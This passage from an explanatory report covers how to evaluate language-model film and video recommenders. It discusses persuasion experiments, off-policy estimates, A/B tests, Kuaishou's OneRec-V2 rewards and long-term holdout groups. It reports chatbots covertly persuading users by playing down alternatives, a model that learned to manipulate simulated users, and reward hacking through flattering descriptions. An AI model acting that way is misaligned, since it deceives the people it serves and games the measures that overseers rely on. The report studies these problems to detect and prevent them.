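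| How the system promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

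The chat format alone made little difference. The large increase came from instructing the models to persuade, and labels did not reduce it by a statistically significant amount. Models told to persuade praised the promoted books and played down the others. Playing down the others was more closely associated with success, and a factual check of the promoted book's description would miss it.

The researchers also tested whether people valued their choices by offering them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After people learned which books the system had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share hardly changed in the search group.

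Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. But the chatbots drew their promoted books from the closest matches to each request, so many were probably reasonable choices anyway. The experiment also ended before anyone could read a book, so it shows that persuaded people still wanted their books, but not whether they would enjoy them.

Small changes in an explanation's wording can affect people's choices. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports two experiments with 529 people, who chose instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. Mentioning only recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate had almost no effect on choices. When the explanation described the environmental benefit, 69% chose a more sustainable option, and when it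 described what other customers had chosen, 67% did. Satisfaction with the choice did not fall.

The environmental claims almost always matched the product records, but the researchers did not check whether other customers had made the choices that some explanations described. The persuasion may therefore be less legitimate than it looks. "Many guests chose this hotel" is false if nobody counted the guests, even if the hotel's certificate is real.

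*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with language models shifted people's opinions even when the models hadn't been told to persuade. Its experiments concerned opinions rather than products, and none of these three projects tested a model tuned on predicted ratings. Such a model might learn persuasive tactics without being told to.

### Telling good persuasion from bad

Conversation logs are weak evidence on this question. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) points out that a recommendation in a log does not show that the person bought the product or liked it. The film service needs to assign descriptions at random, then track what people watch and how they later feel about it.

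The service should ask some subscribers how much they expect to like a film before they watch it, and compare this with their rating afterwards. A large drop suggests that the description oversold the film. A small drop is less conclusive, because the description may also have influenced the later rating. The service can ask for another rating after a few weeks, when subscribers are less likely to remember the wording clearly. It can also check whether they finished the film, and ask whether they would choose it again now that they know how the service promoted it.

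The comparison also has to include what people would have watched otherwise. Suppose a persuasive but accurate description leads Joe to a film he rates 4.0 stars, when with neutral descriptions he would have chosen one he'd rate 4.5. He enjoyed the film, but the persuasion left him worse off. To detect this, the service has to compare the satisfaction of everyone who saw persuasive descriptions with that of everyone who saw neutral ones, including people who chose other films or none.

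For longer-term changes, the service needs a standard for what informed people would come to like. *DeliberationBench* (2026) addresses a similar problem in politics by comparing chatbots' influence on people's views with that of Deliberative Polls, in which people discuss policy proposals with one another. A film service could show some subscribers trailers and independent reviews of Korean dramas and see how their interest changes. If the recommender changes tastes in the same direction as the trailers and reviews, and people still like the films months later, it is probably helping them find films they enjoy. If their interest disappears when the service switches to neutral descriptions, the recommender's wording probably caused most of it.

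## Testing with real users before and after release

A tuned model can reach its target predicted rating before any subscriber has seen its recommendations. The film service can then run six tests, and it makes sense to start with those that cost least and put no subscriber at risk.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ratings | Whether the predictor is accurate on films that people chose and rated | Errors on films that people rarely saw |
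| Second predictor, not used in training | Whether the gain depends on errors peculiar to the first predictor | Errors that both predictors share |
| Estimate from logged data | Roughly how subscribers would have rated the tuned model's recommendations | Films missing from the log |
| Blind human comparison | Whether people prefer the new recommendations without knowing their source | Whether people enjoy the films |
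| A/B test | Whether the model changes behaviour and ratings over a few weeks | Slow changes |
| Long-running holdout group | Whether the difference lasts for months | Which of several later changes caused it |

Failing either of the first two tests is a good reason to stop, but passing them is weak evidence because, as *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) points out, ranking models trained on past data score unfamiliar outputs unreliably.

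### Estimates from logged data

Suppose the old recommender chose among three films for people like Joe, and the log holds 1,000 of these recommendations, each with a rating. The tuned model would choose among the same films with different probabilities.

| Film | Old system | Tuned model | Weight | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| B | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 3.6 |
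| C | 10% | 50% | 5 | 4.2 |

Each weight is the tuned model's probability divided by the old system's. The estimate is the average of the ratings after multiplying each by its weight:

(500 × 3.4 × 0.4 + 400 × 3.6 × 0.75 + 100 × 4.2 × 5) / 1,000 = 3.86

The old system's average was 3.56, so the tuned model looks 0.3 stars better, and no subscriber had to try it. Statisticians call this method inverse propensity scoring. The weighted average of the 1,000 ratings is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 360, because more than half of the total comes from the 100 ratings of film C.

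The method becomes unreliable when the tuned model recommends films that the old system rarely showed. Suppose a fifth of its recommendations are for a film that appears once in the log. That single rating has a weight of 200, so it adds 1.0 to the estimate if it is 5 stars and 0.2 if it is 1 star.

If the old system never showed the film, the formula counts its share of the recommendations as zero stars. With an average of 3.9 stars for the other films, the estimate would be about 3.1, however highly people might rate the missing one. Dividing by the sum of the weights brings the estimate back to 3.9, but this assumes that the missing film is as good as the rest. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes this bias as a particular risk in large catalogues, where the old system covers only a small fraction of the items. Tuning makes the bias worse by moving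 probability towards films the starting model rarely recommended.

Filling in the missing ratings with a model is a partial remedy, but it doesn't help if that model is the service's own rating predictor, because the estimate is then just the predicted rating again. Some recommenders always show the same person the same ranking, so the log contains no variation to reweight. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) instead uses the randomness in what people click. That should help when the tuned model reorders films already on the list, but presumably not when it recommends films that were never on it.

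Real logs also lack many ratings, so *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) models both which items the system chose and which outcomes it observed. The surest remedy is to collect better data in advance. If the service picks 1% of its recommendations at random, a million recommendations will include about two random picks of each of its 5,000 films. That is too few to judge a single film but enough to compare large groups, such as obscure films that have high predicted ratings.

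### Blind comparisons and A/B tests

In a blind comparison, the service shows people one list from the starting model and one from the tuned model, in random order and with the same neutral descriptions. It asks which list they would rather choose from. This test covers films that are missing from the log, but people are mostly judging films they haven't seen.

Human judgements are also useful alongside live results, because orders alone don't show whether search results fit the searches better. *OneSearch-V2* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for Kuaishou's shopping search. Orders rose by 2.11%, and in manual evaluation the share of good result pages improved by 1.37% and relevance by 1.65%.

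A service that A/B tests the tuned model against its existing recommender should also give a third group of users the starting model. Otherwise, it can't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of switching to a language model. Zou and colleagues did this in JD's month-long test of GenRec, giving the supervised and tuned models 10% of the traffic each.

Live results can differ sharply from offline scores. In the JD experiments by Xu and colleagues, the fixed mix of GRPO and supervised training raised the predicted click score of the top ten products to 0.239, higher than GRPO alone did, but it had no clear effect in the live test.

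Average ratings can be a misleading outcome for an A/B test, because only some people rate. Suppose 100 subscribers with the old model give an average of 3.8 stars. With the tuned model, 20 people who would have given 3 stars lose interest and rate nothing, and the other 80 rate exactly as before. The average rises to 4.0, though nobody is happier. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) recommends outcomes that have a value for everyone in the test, such as revenue per user with zeros included. The service could count the films each subscriber finished, and ask a random sample of viewers how much they liked them. It should also set the decision date in advance, since stopping at the first significant result distorts the findings.

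Recommenders also keep learning during a test, which complicates testing. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign in which celebrities on a short-video platform urged late-night users to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender showing people more celebrity videos after their reactions revealed an interest in them.

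Testing a tuned model against the old one also produces new training data. If both models train on a shared log, the old one can learn from users' responses to the tuned one's recommendations, which shrinks the measured difference between them. Separate logs prevent this, but the tuned model then learns from less data than it would after release.

### OneRec-V2: rewards from what people watched

Kuaishou has also used live reactions as the reward itself. The original OneRec took its reward from the P-Score, a learned preference score. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that can learn from how long people watched the videos they were shown. The reward takes three steps:

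1. Group the user's past videos by length, since people spend longer on long videos.
2. Within the right group, find the share of videos that the user watched for no longer than the new one.
3. Give +1 to videos in the top quarter of the training batch by this share, −1 to any video the user marked as disliked, and 0 to the rest.

Suppose Joe watches 24 seconds of a 30-second clip. He watched 17 of his last 20 clips of similar length for 24 seconds or less, so the clip scores 85%. If the top quarter of the batch starts at 80%, the clip earns +1. Ann watches nearly every clip to the end, so if she watched 24 seconds of the same clip, it might rank near the bottom of her history and earn 0.

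This corrects for habits and video length, but it also discards the overall level of interest. If Joe's feed gradually gets worse, the history used for comparison gets worse too, so some of his clips will still get +1.

Kuaishou first tested whether it matters which system's recommendations users were reacting to in the training data. Compared with the original OneRec, training only on reactions to the older system's videos raised time in the main app by 0.17%, but videos watched fell by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%. When the training data included reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, time rose by 0.23%, videos watched by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. These results fit the problem with logged data, where reactions to an old system's choices are a poor guide to what a new model should recommend.

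The company then compared three rewards in live tests. The table shows changes from the original OneRec.

| App and measure | Learned reward | Direct feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, time in app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Kuaishou, likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Kuaishou, comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Kuaishou Lite, time in app | +0.16% | +0.21% | +0.21% |
| Kuaishou Lite, likes | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
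| Kuaishou Lite, comments | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

All three versions also had a new architecture, so only the differences between the columns reflect the choice of reward. Direct feedback beat the learned reward on time spent by only 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points, and the company gives no margins of error. In the previous test, the same direct-feedback set-up raised time spent by 0.23% in the main app and 0.35% in Kuaishou Lite. Those figures differ from the table by 0.07 and 0.14 points, so the lead over the learned reward may well be chance. The differences in likes and comments are much larger and more convincing.

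Each version did best at roughly what its reward measured. The P-Score combines likes, comments and other reactions, while the direct reward mostly measures watch time. The comparison doesn't show which version satisfied people more, because nobody asked them. People may comment more because they are delighted or because they are arguing, and they may spend more time in the app because the videos are better or because they have more trouble stopping.

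#### Does direct feedback avoid reward hacking?

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* states that rewards based on user feedback can avoid reward hacking. This is true of one kind, where a model exploits a predictor's mistakes about unseen videos, because no predictor scores the videos. Direct feedback also avoids the extra computation needed to generate and score videos.

But watch time is still a proxy. A clip that keeps hinting at a revelation can hold Joe for 30 seconds and leave him annoyed, and the reward would be +1 unless he pressed "dislike". In the chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users gave their approval directly, and the model still learned to manipulate them. Direct feedback removes the errors that come from predicting users' reactions, but users can still react favourably to something that doesn't satisfy them.

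Kuaishou chose direct feedback alone for the full version, partly to keep the system simple. In a one-week test on 5% of traffic, this version raised time spent in the two apps by 0.47% and 0.74% compared with the original OneRec. A seven-day retention measure rose by only 0.07% and 0.03%.

The new model handled only about a quarter of the requests in that test. In a separate group where it handled all requests, likes rose by 15.0% and 12.8%, but views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. Cluster density, which presumably reflects how similar the recommended videos are, rose by 11.7% and 7.9%. A service that tests a new model on only some requests may therefore underestimate the model's side effects. A week-long test is also too short to show what happens if creators stop making videos that nobody sees.

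### Do short tests predict the long run?

Companies seldom wait a year before releasing a change, so they use short-term measures to forecast long-term ones. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked such forecasts against 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation, with 1,098 test groups. They predicted each 63-day effect from the first 14 days of data. The forecast and the actual result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

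This is less impressive than it sounds, because 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right just as often. The 63-day measure was also a daily average that included the first 14 days. Of the changes that looked worth launching after two weeks, 79% still did after two months, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. The forecast identified 65% of the changes worth launching.

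*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 26 experts, including staff from 15 online platforms. Most agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually have the same sign but can differ a lot in size. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. Systematic public evidence is scarce, and because companies tend to end obviously bad tests early, there are few long records of harmful changes.

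The exceptions matter here because several involve the quality of recommendations:

- Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and low-quality advertising sites for a random group of users. After a month they were more active, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than other users.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.
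- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches, but they gradually came back less often.

A test of a few weeks would have favoured the wrong version in the first two cases. A tuned recommender that has learned to pick films with misleading appeal could produce the same pattern.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind such forecasts. The change must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, and the relationship between the two must be the same as in the earlier data. Tuning can undermine both assumptions. Suppose that in past tests, higher ratings went with fewer cancellations because better films improved both. If a tuned model raises ratings by flattering people in its descriptions, cancellations need not fall. One expert at the workshop gave a similar example. If activity on day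 7 predicts activity on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 activity but breaks its link with day-60 activity.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that, among short-term signals, saving items and exploring them in depth best predicted later retention, while heavy shallow browsing was often misleading. These were correlations, so people who save items may simply be keener users. Pinterest tested a related idea in a two-month experiment with about 12 million users per group, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). A recommender that modelled return visits to saved items increased clicks on such visits by 0.95% to 1.42%.

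*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spotify system that predicts how much people will engage with a podcast over 60 days from what they have done so far. The system updates its prediction as more evidence arrives and tracks how uncertain it is. In a live test, it worked significantly better than a version without these early signals. Spotify now uses the idea in production.

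There is much less evidence about later satisfaction. Meta and Kuaishou both improved survey answers in the tests described earlier, but those tests measured satisfaction during the experiment, not months afterwards. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that most ranking changes are too small to have a detectable effect on overall satisfaction. Even a major change to Facebook's ranking in 2018 raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%. Several platforms found that predicted answers to questions about individual items correlated with long-term retention, but the correlation depended on how the question was worded. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, the developers of the news service POPROX say they know of little or no published research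 on how people's experience of a recommender changes over time.

A holdout group is the most direct way to find out. After release, the service keeps a small random group of subscribers on the old model for many months and compares them with everyone else. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even for companies with good forecasts.

The service has to give the holdout group every later improvement that doesn't involve the new model, or the comparison will measure all the changes together. It also has to keep counting people who cancel, and wait long enough for the results. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* gives the example of a streaming service that enrols users over twelve weeks and measures 90-day retention. Four months after the start, that service knows the result for only about a third of those users.

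### A release decision

Suppose the film service runs a four-week A/B test with 20,000 subscribers per group and collects 2,000 ratings per group by surveying a random sample of viewings. Its target predicted rating is 4.1, at which it expected an actual average of 3.8. All results below are invented, and the margins are 95% margins of error.

| Measure (invented results) | Requirement set before the test | Starting model | Tuned model | Met? |
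|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted rating | At least 4.1 | 3.46 | 4.12 | Yes |
| Average from a second predictor | Higher than the starting model's | 3.48 | 3.71 | Yes |
| Average surveyed rating | Higher than the starting model's | 3.46 | 3.62 (+0.16 ± 0.06) | Yes |
| Surveyed ratings of 1 or 2 stars | At most 2 points more | 14% | 19% (+5 ± 2.3) | No |
| Subscribers who watched anything in week four | At most 0.5 points fewer | 91.0% | 89.8% (−1.2 ± 0.6) | No |

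The service should not release this model. The predicted rating rose by 0.66 stars but the surveyed rating rose by only 0.16, so about a quarter of the predicted gain was real. Subscribers who answered the survey did like the films more on average, so the smaller gain alone would not rule out a release. But the tuned model also made more bad recommendations, which did not show in the average because other films got more 5-star ratings. Subscribers who got a bad recommendation may have been less likely to come back, and the survey could not reach those who stopped watching.

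The fall in week four could be temporary, like the early fall at YouTube. But YouTube's fall came after it removed low-quality videos, whereas this model recommends more films that people dislike. Even the smallest fall within the margin of error, 0.6 points, exceeds the limit.

The service could return to a saved version with a predicted rating of around 3.9, or retrain the model with a penalty on the predicted probability of 1 or 2 stars. It should also recalculate its target from the new survey ratings and test the next version on different subscribers. If that version showed a fall of 0.3 ± 0.6 points in week four, the result would not be statistically significant, but the true fall could be as large as 0.9 points, so the service would need a larger test before releasing the model.

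Setting the limits requires judgement. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past experiments to estimate the long-term returns from different launch rules. A service without that many past experiments has to judge how many lost viewers a better average rating is worth.

If a later version passes, the service can release it to 95% of subscribers and keep the old model for the rest. With a million subscribers, this holdout group would have 50,000 people, and the margin of error for the share still watching would be about 0.3 points. The service could compare the groups after three, six and twelve months, and restore the old model if the share still watching with the new model falls clearly below the limit.
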